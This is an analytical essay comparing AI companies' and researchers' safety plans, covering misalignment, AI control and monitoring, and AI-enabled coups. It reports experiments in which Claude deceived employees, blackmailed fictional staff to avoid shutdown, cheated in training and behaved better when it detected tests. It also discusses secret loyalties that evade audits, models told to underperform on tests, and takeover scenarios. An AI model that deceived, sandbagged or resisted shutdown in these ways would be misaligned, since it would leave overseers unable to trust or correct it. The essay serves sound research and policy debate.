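For misuse, the goal is to surround early systems with safeguards strong enough to prevent serious harm even if the model itself is trying to cause it. The same safeguards would protect against both criminals and a misaligned AI, much like Google DeepMind's second line of defence. Combining the two makes sense because a company often can't know in advance which it will face. Bowman says Anthropic's researchers still hadn't settled how much of the danger before superhuman AI would come from each.

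In the first chapter, he ranks staying close to the most advanced AI as "perhaps our top priority", subject to safety rules that could be very demanding. He argues that a company can't study the dangers of the best models without having them. Amodei has since defended a similar strategy as a "race to the top", in which a leading company makes good practices attractive to its rivals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company that races to superintelligence to set an example also encourages everyone else to race there. He thinks this is worthwhile only if the company's safety practices are good enough, and that they are far from it.

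On societal resilience, Bowman argues that Anthropic should help governments protect things like critical infrastructure, because it can't be sure it has its own risks under control and certainly can't count on every other developer to control theirs. He mostly leaves disruption from AI that works well, such as changes in the job market, to others. Anthropic lacks the expertise, authority and legitimacy to fix it alone, he writes, so it should support and inform those who can.

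AI welfare falls outside the five risks set out at the start because the AI might be the victim. Bowman expects future systems to have plans and goals, form relationships with people, and at least act as if they had preferences and emotions. Nobody knows whether that would make them conscious. He thinks a company that waits until the question is urgent is unlikely to find a defensible answer, so he wants a small AI welfare programme early on and larger concessions later, as long as these don't undermine safety.

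### The empty third chapter

Bowman hopes that by Chapter 3, governments will have taken over and Anthropic will already have made its most important decisions. If the company is still making major decisions about superhuman AI, he thinks its main aim should be to pass them to institutions with the "democratic legitimacy" and wisdom to make them. Some of those institutions may not exist yet, and he doesn't say how they would come about or what the company should do if no suitable institution is ready.

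No goal on the list addresses leaders who would rather keep those decisions for themselves. A few goals would make that harder, though they are meant to catch errors and overconfidence. Independent teams inside the company would check its safety claims, its board would approve the riskiest releases, and respected outside organisations would ideally judge those decisions too.

One example is Bowman's LeCun Test, named after Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who is sceptical of such risks. Suppose another company adopted Anthropic's safety policy and put someone in charge who thought AGI safety was mostly nonsense. A well-written policy would still make that company behave safely, or at least fail visibly. But that person is only careless, and someone who wanted power would try harder to hide what they were doing. Bowman also expects security in Chapter 2 to become strict enough to cut most researchers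 off from parts of their work. This would protect the model from foreign spies, but it would also leave fewer people able to notice what the leaders were doing with it.

### Amodei's five risks

Anthropic's chief executive has written about that danger directly. Dario Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appears in a data centre around 2027. It can think and act ten times for every once that anybody else can. If you were a national security adviser, he asks, what would you worry about? He gives five answers:

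1. **Autonomy.** The country might have hostile aims of its own.
2. **Misuse for destruction.** Terrorists might hire its citizens.
3. **Misuse for seizing power.** A dictator or a rogue company might control it.
4. **Economic disruption.** It might put masses of people out of work or concentrate wealth, even if it is peaceful.
5. **Indirect effects.** The new technology it creates might change the world too quickly.

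Amodei, who calls misalignment "autonomy", thinks training produces all sorts of strange behaviour, and that one dangerous and persistent kind in a capable enough system would be enough to cause a disaster. He rejects the view that AI will simply do what people train it to do, because developers already see too many examples of deception and cheating. He also rejects the argument that training will inevitably make AI seek power. According to that argument, gaining power helps with almost any goal, so an AI that has learned to pursue many goals will learn to seek power in general. Amodei considers this too neat, since AI systems have surprised people who reasoned about them from first principles.

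He draws some of his evidence from Anthropic's own experiments. When researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, it deceived and undermined the company's employees. When they told Claude it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. In another experiment, they told Claude not to cheat in training but left it ways to do so. Once it had cheated, it behaved destructively in other ways too, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved this by telling it that cheating in training was allowed. This odd remedy illustrates how poorly anyone can predict these systems.

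Critics call such experiments artificial. Amodei replies that real training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used Anthropic's real training environments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes tell that it was being tested, which is a more troubling finding for both companies. When researchers altered another model internally so that it believed nobody was testing it, it became more misaligned. If a model behaves better under observation, good test results are weaker evidence that it is safe.

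Amodei's worry about misuse centres on biology. Until now, the people able to release a plague have mostly been highly trained scientists with a lot to lose, and few of them have wanted to. AI could give that ability to someone with the motive but not the training. Anthropic uses a separate system to block answers about biological weapons, which in some models accounts for close to 5% of the running cost. A rival could save that money by dropping the filter, so Amodei doesn't think voluntary measures will last.

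### AI companies as a threat

Amodei writes that people should probably worry "substantially more" about the third risk, seizing power, than about destruction by individuals and small groups. Dictators today depend on people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance by AI would remove that limit.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ranks who might use AI to build a dictatorship by the severity of the risk. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies themselves. He admits that it's "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to include the last group. AI companies control data centres and the best models, know better than anyone how to use them, and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every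 day. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do would be illegal or look very suspicious. But he thinks a company could, for example, use its products to brainwash its customers, and that the public should watch for this.

This goes beyond Bowman's checklist and Google DeepMind's four areas, and it came three months before Altman's warning about "a small handful of companies". But ranking AI companies fourth makes it easier to argue that a company like Anthropic should stay ahead, since the main danger is then the Chinese government. The order is less obvious if obedient AI could let a few people rule without anyone's help, because the people who train the systems would have them first.

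In a passage of the essay quoted by the personal blog cyanbane, Amodei writes that leaders of the AI boom should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power. He compares them with Rockefeller and Carnegie, who felt they owed something to society. Giving up control of a system that could outthink every government would be harder than giving away a fortune, as those two did, and an appeal to generosity does nothing about leaders who aren't generous.

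### Slowing down to work on alignment

By September 2026 Amodei's emphasis had shifted. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) opens by listing three risks: losing control of AI, its misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. The list doesn't include using AI to seize power, although Amodei still gives the danger of leaving AI to authoritarian states as a reason to build it.

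He had two reasons for wanting to slow down, both about control. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development and might advance too fast for people to understand it. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July. The attack did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

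In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* (2026), he wants them to spend the time on careful operations, alignment, testing and understanding models' inner workings. A list from developers who mainly feared criminals would include much more about filters and checks on customers.

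At the end of November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlining a law that would include outside testing and a limit on how quickly companies can use a new model to build the next one. Anthropic also took steps by itself. The Japanese news site Mynavi News reports in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) that the company postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January 2027 at the earliest, to better protect the weights and improve alignment. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than a hundred to follow. It will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a record-setting model before using that model to make its successor more capable, so that human researchers have time to examine it.

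Two weeks is a short time to examine a system that may behave differently when it recognises a test, and Amodei himself wants the law to require much more. Still, these measures are a burden to a company, and one that planned only for benefits and misuse would have little reason to take them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind never planned only for those. OpenAI mostly did until the summer of 2026, when the behaviour of its own agents forced it to reconsider.

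Critics question who should set limits on AI development. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but asks whether anyone should let the industry police itself, particularly when the proposal comes from the company that is winning the race. Amodei partly agrees, writing in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Others want a limit that no company could negotiate. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

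### What Anthropic tells Claude to refuse

Anthropic has one safeguard aimed directly at its own leaders, in Claude's constitution, the statement of values that the company uses to train Claude. Amodei describes the constitution as mostly broad principles with a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping to make biological weapons. The version that Anthropic published in January 2026 also absolutely prohibits Claude from helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. Claude should also refuse to help with less extreme illegitimate concentrations of power, even if Anthropic asks.

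Anthropic argues that people trying to seize power illegitimately have historically needed soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens to cooperate, and have failed when enough of them refused. If AI can do the work of these people, their cooperation is no longer needed. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that such a plan requires, and to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the method is fair, such as winning an election or building a better product, and whether the power remains subject to checks by courts, voters or the press. It should also be suspicious of secrecy.

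This limits what a chief executive could do with Claude, but it conflicts with Anthropic's plans for misalignment. Even if Claude has strong evidence of extreme misconduct by Anthropic, the constitution allows it only to stop helping. It must not deceive the company, sabotage its work, copy itself elsewhere or resist retraining. Anthropic has a good reason for this rule, because an AI that fought its developer whenever it thought the developer was wrong would be very dangerous if its judgement were faulty. But a leader who disliked Claude's refusals could retrain it until it stopped refusing. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's mainstream models, and the company acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

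So outsiders would need to see what the company trains as well as what it sells. Amodei has promised to let evaluators in. He wants them to have access much like an employee's and to examine how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished product, so they might notice a version of Claude without the prohibition. But Mowshowitz reports that AI companies have given evaluators somewhat less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

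## Independent checklists that focus on misalignment

When Marius Hobbhahn wrote his own plan at the start of 2025, he considered Bowman's checklist insufficient for the stakes, though he added that Bowman probably hadn't meant it as an extensive plan. Hobbhahn's plan is narrower, because Bowman's checklist covers AI welfare and helping governments, whereas Hobbhahn concentrates on getting through the next few years without an AI that secretly works against its makers. Several other researchers outside the big developers have also written plans that focus on misalignment. Some of them have written much broader plans too, and a plan's breadth depends largely on who they expect to act on it.

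### Three months and two conditions

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn gives three reasons to plan for AGI by 2027. AI has improved faster than most people expected. AI companies forecast similar dates, and so do some former employees, who have less reason to exaggerate. He also sees no fundamental obstacle between today's methods and an AI that can replace a top researcher. The main counterargument he mentions is that a hardware shortage could slow progress even after AI starts to improve itself. His date may be early, but OpenAI's forecast for its automated researcher is not much later.

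Hobbhahn allows himself a delay of up to three months, which may be more than a company would accept. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI. He asked an audience of about a hundred people, some 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies, how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it had fully automated its research, and how much of that lead it would give up to develop AI more safely. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), the typical answer was a lead of about three months, of which the company would give up a third. A show of hands is weak evidence, but it suggests that a real company might accept a delay of only one month.

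Hobbhahn thinks the company must achieve at least two things within his three months. One is to secure the model's weights and the secrets behind its training. By the time an AI can replace a top researcher, he wants protection of at least level 4 on the think tank RAND's five-level scale for this kind of security. Otherwise a thief could take the model, or the model could copy itself out, and nobody could ensure that whoever ran the copy used any safety measures. In the comments, one reader concluded from Google's own safety framework that Google was still below level 3 and couldn't withstand ordinary insiders or terrorist groups. Another, who had worked at Google, thought Google already had better digital security than the US government.

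The other condition is that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research, perhaps tenfold, is not successfully scheming. Scheming means hiding its real aims from the people who oversee it, and Hobbhahn can tolerate this if the company notices or stops the scheme from working. He singles out this AI because the company would use it to do perhaps a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year, and would then rely on the results to align the next system. Like Google DeepMind's researchers, he fears that a misaligned AI would sabotage this work.

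Hobbhahn's plan is complete once there is an AI aligned enough to help with the remaining problems, which he expects to happen around 2028. One commenter objected that the plan didn't cover the risk that other people could then steal or rebuild the AI. Another wanted all such plans to explain what people will do once they have an aligned superintelligence.

### What the company would do

Hobbhahn sorts his measures into two layers and thinks a plan without the first would very likely end in catastrophe. The first layer begins with readable reasoning. Many advanced models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and he wants companies to keep that reasoning in plain language and true to the model's actual reasons. He wants them to accept running costs twice as high for ordinary uses and up to five times as high for high-stakes ones.

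As long as people can read the model's reasoning, the company's main defence is monitoring. If the reasoning becomes unreadable, the main defence is control, which starts from the assumption that the model is scheming. In either case, Hobbhahn wants the other method as a backup. Both methods resemble Google DeepMind's second line of defence, in which developers treat the AI like an untrusted employee.

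The first layer also includes strong security, better tests and a much deeper understanding of scheming. Punishing a model for scheming might stop the scheming or only teach the model to hide it, and Hobbhahn wants researchers to find out when each happens. He also suggests searching 100 million real answers for signs of scheming. Outsiders would need a developer's cooperation to do this, because developers hold the data.

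His second layer contains better training methods, basic research, openness about the company's reasoning, and a safety-first culture. He ranks basic research here because he thinks waiting for a fundamental solution is too risky with two or three years left.

Hobbhahn calls this plan a "throw the kitchen sink at the problem" approach and acknowledges that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might also refuse to make sacrifices for readable reasoning. He doesn't estimate how much each measure would reduce the risk. One commenter liked the measures but thought Hobbhahn exaggerated the danger of leaving any of them out, because readable reasoning and monitoring alone would very likely stop the first AI research assistant from scheming successfully. The reply conceded that leaving measures out wouldn't make catastrophe certain, but maintained that the risk would be far higher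 than humanity should accept. This disagreement affects how narrow a plan needs to be, since a company could spend some of its remaining effort on other dangers if one or two safeguards provide most of the protection.

### The assumptions Hobbhahn leaves aside

After his two conditions, Hobbhahn lists some other things that he wants to be true and doesn't examine:

- The leaders of AI companies are "trustworthy enough" and would actually use the first such AI for alignment and other safety research.
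- No war breaks out that would pull resources away from safety.
- International governance of AI is sufficiently good.
- Nobody outside the company, such as a foreign government, sabotages the training of its models.

He says the full list is very long and doesn't examine it, to keep the plan minimal. At least one of these assumptions is in tension with his own forecast that there will be no major international treaties.

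The reason Hobbhahn gives isn't good enough, because the plan depends on trustworthy leaders. They are not an extra like the airbags in his comparison with a car. Suppose a company meets both of his conditions: it keeps its weights secure, and its first automated researchers aren't scheming. If its leaders then tell those researchers to build a stronger AI as fast as possible, the company gets none of the safety research that the conditions were supposed to make possible.

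Hobbhahn is much less trusting of the staff. He thinks the safety culture he wants exists today only in militaries, if anywhere, and that AI companies probably can't build it in time. So he would place significant restrictions on most employees. He adds that once AI does most of the work, it might make sense for a company to dismiss its least trustworthy people and give their computing power to the rest. He asks leaders to agree on what evidence would make them pause, but suggests no restrictions on them. If the leaders turned out to be untrustworthy, his measures would leave fewer employees in a position to object.

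### Karnofsky's playbook

Hobbhahn also names an earlier list, from a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky's method is "nearcasting". *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, explains this as answering strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world much like today's. He uses "transformative AI" more loosely than Bowman, to mean AI powerful enough to change the world. Both he and Hobbhahn base their plans on companies and methods that already exist.

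The post also includes a story that helps explain why these authors worry about misalignment more than other risks. Companies use AI for customer service, and it sometimes gives false or offensive answers. They train it not to, and the problem mostly disappears. Later, more capable AI systems fake research data to win approval, or steal money when told to make a profit. The companies train them not to, and the number of recorded incidents falls again. But this time the AI systems have learned to avoid getting caught. The incident charts would look the same if the systems had become honest, so managers have good reason to think the training worked.

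Ordinary business pressure works well against the early failures in the story, because customers notice them and complain. But it gives a company little reason to check whether an AI behaves well only when someone might be watching.

Karnofsky (2023) later collected his recommendations in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. They are alignment research, standards and monitoring, "successful-but-careful AI projects", and information security. He avoids the word "plan" because it implies that, as with starting a company, failure is almost certain unless people do several specific things. He thinks humanity has a real chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stops growing and produces no surprising insights, so he offers measures that each improve the odds without claiming that any is indispensable.

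This view is more hopeful than Hobbhahn's, but both writers rely on the character of whoever is ahead. Karnofsky wants careful AI companies to succeed, though he acknowledges that his readers find this highly controversial and often assume it does more harm than good. Helping a company that only seems careful would bring the danger closer.

### Greenblatt's plans

Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which developed the approach to control that Hobbhahn uses. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) offers different plans depending on how much time the world would be willing to secure for safety work.

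| Plan | Who makes time for safety work | How much time |
|---|---|---|
| A | Countries that cooperate closely | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, by using up its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Almost nobody; a small team inside the company does what it can with limited computing power | Very little |

A fifth plan, E, covers the case with even less will to act. Greenblatt's estimates of the chance of AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. These are one person's guesses, but if they are right, the amount of political will could change the risk about tenfold. Hobbhahn's three months would put his company in Plan C, and the one month that Kokotajlo's audience expected would put it between C and D.

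In 2026 Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project worked out Plan C in more detail, in notes they call a very rough draft. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* reorganises these notes for other readers. The plan is for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. The company prepares until AI has roughly tripled the pace of its AI research, and then gets as much safety work from its AI as it can while guarding against scheming. Once the AI can run both AI research and safety research, the company stops making it more capable. It uses most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy, and then lets the AI manage everything that follows, including designing its successors and making strategic decisions.

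Greenblatt and Larsen write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the plan's most likely outcome, because the company has too little time. They expect real companies to do something much less reasonable.

After the handover, the AI must still deal with competitors who are building less safe systems. Greenblatt and Larsen sketch four ways this could end without a misaligned superintelligence. The leading company could give its competitors a way to align their AI that takes few resources, or it could outpace them. It could get regulators to stop them or make them use the safe method. Or it could sabotage them, for example by planting secret loyalties (hidden dispositions to serve a particular person or group) in their AI. Greenblatt and Larsen include the company taking over the world in this last category.

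They list these as possibilities and don't recommend all of them. They also discuss a company that lets itself fall behind, devotes everything to safety and shares what it learns, though they doubt any chief executive would agree. But a plan that aims only to prevent misaligned superintelligence can meet its goal even if one company ends up ruling everyone else.

### The case for a narrow plan

There are good reasons to accept that limitation. Most harms from misuse or job losses leave people in charge, so they can pass laws, rebuild and compensate the victims. If a misaligned AI takes control, nobody can correct the mistake. This is a strong reason to put misalignment on any short list, but a weaker reason to leave out power concentration, because a dictator with an obedient AI might be just as hard to remove.

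Specialists are also scarce. In Greenblatt's Plan D, a small team has to decide how to use its limited computing power. Hobbhahn thinks that nobody has tried very hard to make monitoring work, and that control needs roughly a hundred times more work than Redwood has done. People who can do this work are unlikely to be the best people to redesign the tax system. If they spend a year on unemployment, they will be working as amateurs in economics, and AI control will lose a significant part of its staff.

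Lack of time adds to the pressure. Hobbhahn says his post is already heavily triaged, and that a great plan would have a third, fourth and fifth layer that he doesn't describe. Two commenters disagreed about how far triage should go. One thought it about 80% likely that AI progress will depend mainly on clever algorithms, which leak easily, so that a plan that relies on a few well-guarded companies would fail. The other replied that governance is more or less useless in that case, so planners should mostly ignore that case and prepare for ones where they can make a difference. The first didn't want to give up on 80% of cases. Ignoring a case is sound triage only if it really is hopeless, and even the second commenter suggested work on alignment and on making biotechnology less risky.

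Finally, other people already work on misuse. Hobbhahn expects that some companies already watch for users who try to trick a model into giving forbidden answers. Karnofsky's story shows why they would, since harmful answers embarrass a company and drive away its customers. Companies will therefore probably address such answers without advice from independent researchers. Hobbhahn's list also covers some misuse, because strong security stops thieves as well as an AI trying to escape. He also wants to prevent employees from retraining models without supervision, which would make it harder for one of them to give a model a secret loyalty.

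Together, these are good reasons for an individual researcher to specialise. Some people go further and argue that an aligned AI would solve the remaining problems for us. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, disputes this. Specialising works if someone else covers the other problems. Other people are at least trying to address misuse and economic policy. But an AI company is a poor choice to address whether its own leaders are trustworthy, and a plan addressed to that company can't easily assign the job to anyone else.

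### When governments take part

In a comment on Hobbhahn's post, Akash objected that it needed a longer name, something like a short-timeline plan for a world in which governments stay out and the plan relies mostly on technical tools. Someone who assumed the opposite would write a very different list.

In Akash's examples, researchers would demonstrate dangerous AI abilities to officials, and would choose and train people to explain misalignment to senior policymakers. Governments would prepare for emergencies. Someone would draft proposals for a national or international AI project in case politicians suddenly wanted one. Companies that had fallen far behind would decide in advance whether to merge with the leader or jointly press governments to take the risks seriously.

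He also doubted that anyone could be confident governments would stay out. Few people predicted how much attention ChatGPT would attract in Washington, and the September 11 attacks led quickly to the Patriot Act. Hobbhahn welcomed the comment and suggested someone write a companion piece with governance as the main lever. So far his assumption has held up fairly well. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and Hobbhahn had allowed for compulsory outside audits. Still, if Greenblatt's numbers are roughly right, moving the world from Plan D towards Plan B or A might reduce the risk of takeover more than any improvement to a company's monitoring.

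On 9 July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario close to that companion piece. Its six authors, who include Greenblatt, Larsen and Kokotajlo, describe what they call Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They write that the plan is a recommendation and that they don't expect governments to follow it.

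The authors cover far more than misalignment. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, they put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 30%, and also warn about extreme concentration of power, mass unemployment and war. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, describes many of the remedies:

| Risk | What Plan A prescribes |
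|---|---|
| Misalignment | Hold AI at about the level of the best human experts until researchers can reliably align something stronger |
| Misuse | Confine AI-assisted industry to zones that all the countries monitor, so that nobody can secretly make biological weapons |
| Power concentration | Publish all AI research and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders |
| Societal disruption | Pay every American a dividend, starting at $25,000 a year in 2033 |
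| Unequal sharing of benefits | Give other countries data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth |

Plan A prescribes action on all five of the risks set out at the start. Hobbhahn simply assumes that no war disrupts the work and that company leaders are trustworthy, whereas Plan A addresses both. It argues that the race itself makes war more likely, because a country that is about to lose might attack its rival's data centres first. It also argues that even if a company aligns its AI, a tiny group of people, possibly one person, would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. Plan A is meant to avoid relying on that group's good intentions.

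Governments can do things that a company's safety team can't. In Plan A, inspectors from both countries track AI chips from the factory and move existing ones to data centres that the other side can monitor. Plan A estimates that this would account for 98.5% of all chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to build a decisive weapon with the chips that remained hidden. This would give the two countries time to work on alignment and let them share the technology without a race.

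The obvious objection is that governments may not cooperate. Semafor's *View* column compares the proposal to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Alexander concedes that America makes only good choices in the proposal, although it is meant to show other countries behaving realistically. He also notes that such agreements tend to fall apart, and that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the aim was careful analysis rather than persuasion.

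Larsen (2026) replies in a follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, that nobody has publicly worked through any rival proposal, such as OpenAI's industrial policy, as a scenario in nearly as much depth. This is a fair defence, because a detailed scenario gives critics something specific to attack, while a general list of principles can hide its difficulties. But the detail doesn't make the scenario likely to come true.

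Another way to compare plans is to count the conditions each depends on. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, a post that calls for plans covering several possible futures, describes a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher as the broadest published so far. Barnett and Scher compare four scenarios and prefer one called "Off Switch and Halt", which depends on the fewest conditions, according to the post. By this measure Plan A looks demanding, since it needs an agreement between two rivals that lasts for more than a decade. Hobbhahn's plan looks easier because only one company has to act, but it also depends on trustworthy leaders, peace, decent international governance and no sabotage, and his post doesn't examine those conditions.

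## The concern that power will concentrate inside AI developers

Hobbhahn's plan only works if a company's leaders use their first automated researchers for safety work. In *AI-enabled coups*, which the research group Forethought published in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what happens if powerful people instead use AI to take over a country. They argue that the danger comes mainly from executives of leading AI companies, heads of state and military officers, and that it exists even in established democracies.

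### Why coups have needed so many people

In episode 46 of the AXRP podcast (2025), Davidson explains to Daniel Filan how coups normally work. In a military coup, officers seize power suddenly and by force. In an executive coup, a leader already in office packs the courts and legislature with supporters until nobody can overrule him, as happened in Venezuela.

His account of military coups comes from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so each tries to end up on the winning side by doing what he expects the rest to do. The plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that the army already supports them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, the soldiers go along with it and it becomes true. A tenth of the army can win this way even if most of the others preferred the old government, because the others have no safe way to learn that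 most of them agree.

The plotters still need officials, workers and soldiers to cooperate afterwards. Davidson mentions military rulers in Ghana who gave up power because so much of society was unhappy with them. A US president who wanted the army's help in breaking the law would have to persuade people who are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be as well.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could do the work of all these people, so a plotter would no longer have to persuade them. They mean AI much stronger than any that existed in 2025. It would beat the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and it would control robots good enough to replace soldiers and factory workers. They estimate that one AI company could run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-level system by 2030. Each copy would work about five times as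 many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. The estimate assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as the human brain, and they acknowledge that robots still need significant technical progress.

A ruler with an AI workforce would be very hard to remove. Strikes would achieve little, because AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the ruler could even replace the allies who helped him win.

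### How it could start inside a company

Davidson considers a coup by a company more speculative than one by a head of state, because history offers few examples. The best known are the "banana republics", where an American fruit company helped arrange a military coup in a poor country. He knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to take over. This is partly because it would need soldiers to operate them and because armies buy from several manufacturers. A company whose AI designed and operated most of an army's weapons would not face either obstacle.

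The coup report describes three developments that would make such a takeover easier: AI that is loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest AI. All three could result from ordinary business decisions.

Suppose a company builds an AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers overrule them because they say this would slow the work down. The company's new workforce will then do unethical things as long as they are legal, which may include giving the next AI a secret loyalty to the chief executive.

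A secretly loyal AI appears to serve the company, its customers and the law while it advances one person's interests. A chief executive who wanted such an AI would have to corrupt only one generation, because that generation would help to build the next and could pass the loyalty on. An army might eventually buy drones whose software had inherited that loyalty.

Researchers have started to test how well auditors could detect secret loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), they planted such loyalties in models of three sizes and then tried to find them with "black-box" methods, which examine only a model's behaviour. These methods mostly failed. They worked better when the auditors knew whom the model served, but the detection rate stayed low. Checks of the training data reliably found the examples that had created the loyalty. However, auditors need access to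 the data to run these checks, and the executive most likely to plant a loyalty could also block that access.

Exclusive access is the closest of the three to current practice, because companies already use their models internally before releasing them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, and they cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. They also expect access to narrow within each company, as security rules keep most employees away from the most dangerous abilities. A chief executive could demand an exemption by arguing that it makes him more productive. Once AI does the research, the company may have no researchers left who need access. Its leaders could then hide a secretly loyal model's abilities by telling it to do badly on tests.

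The report illustrates this with a hypothetical company whose AI replaces its entire staff, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of robots. When the government tries to break the company up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones, uses the drones against key officials and declares himself head of state.

A coup would require a great deal to go right. When Filan asked whether exclusive access alone would be enough for a president to stage one, Davidson said it was unclear, and that it would be enough only if one accepted the "more sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligence. He also sees several obstacles to secret loyalties. Someone could examine a stored copy of the model five years later with a better test. Armies would use hundreds of specialised systems, and the company's general-purpose model would have to corrupt many of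 them without anyone noticing. Armies also already look for sabotage because they worry about foreign spies. A president would face fewer of these obstacles, since he can openly argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief.

### Power that nobody outside can see

Secrecy can help a company gain power even if nobody plans a coup. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research treat "undetected power accumulation" as one of the two main dangers of internal deployment, alongside AI that schemes against its makers. Hobbhahn, also of Apollo, is a co-author, although his own plan took trustworthy leaders for granted.

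People who raise this concern expect AI that does AI research to widen the leading company's advantage. At some point the company may gain more by keeping its best system to itself than by selling it, and outsiders would then have very little evidence of what the system could do.

When a product is public, users complain and journalists investigate, which often pushes the company to fix problems. Internal use "generates no such signals", according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026).

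Stix and colleagues make five recommendations to AI companies. Companies should extend their safety frameworks to internal use, decide who may use the strongest systems and for what, and set up a board and a team to oversee this. They should also tell selected employees and government agencies about a system before using it, and prepare emergency plans with governments. The board and the team would have to oppose the people who run the company, which would be difficult.

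A company could also become extremely powerful openly. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a company with a temporary lead could make it permanent by seizing sources of power that nobody has used yet. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* includes the case of a developer that sells its AI to everyone but captures almost all of the economic gains. An audit for secret loyalties would not detect a problem in that case.

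It is less clear whether that would be a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contains a useful test: anyone who predicts catastrophe has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. The coup report meets this test, at least in theory, because it describes a ruler who controls the army and doesn't need the public. The prediction that an enormously rich company would cause a catastrophe fails it as long as parliaments can still tax the company and courts can still break it up.

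### What companies and governments could do

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend many measures, and some of them need nobody's permission.

| Measure | Could a company adopt it alone? |
|---|---|
| Train AI to obey the law and to refuse to insert secret loyalties | Yes |
| Protect models against the company's own senior executives | Yes, if the executives agree |
| Search models, training data and code for secret loyalties | Yes, but outsiders can't rely on the result unless they can check it |
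| Tell outsiders what internal models can do and who uses the computing power | Partly, because the company can only share sensitive details with people it can trust to keep them |
| Share the strongest AI with several independent groups | Partly, for the same reason |
| Limit by contract how a government may use the AI | No, the government has to agree |
| Buy military AI from several suppliers and divide command of it | No, only governments can do this |
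| Avoid a single national AI project, or build strong checks into it | No, only governments can do this |

Protection against executives is the most unusual measure, because companies mostly design their security against thieves and junior staff. The coup report suggests that different teams of people should control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work, and that several people should review all the code. Someone could also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store it in several places. If the model's fingerprint later changed, people would know someone had altered the model.

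The authors also want AI systems to alert independent people when a user asks for help with a coup. This goes further than Claude's constitution, which lets Claude refuse to help but not report Anthropic to outsiders on its own initiative.

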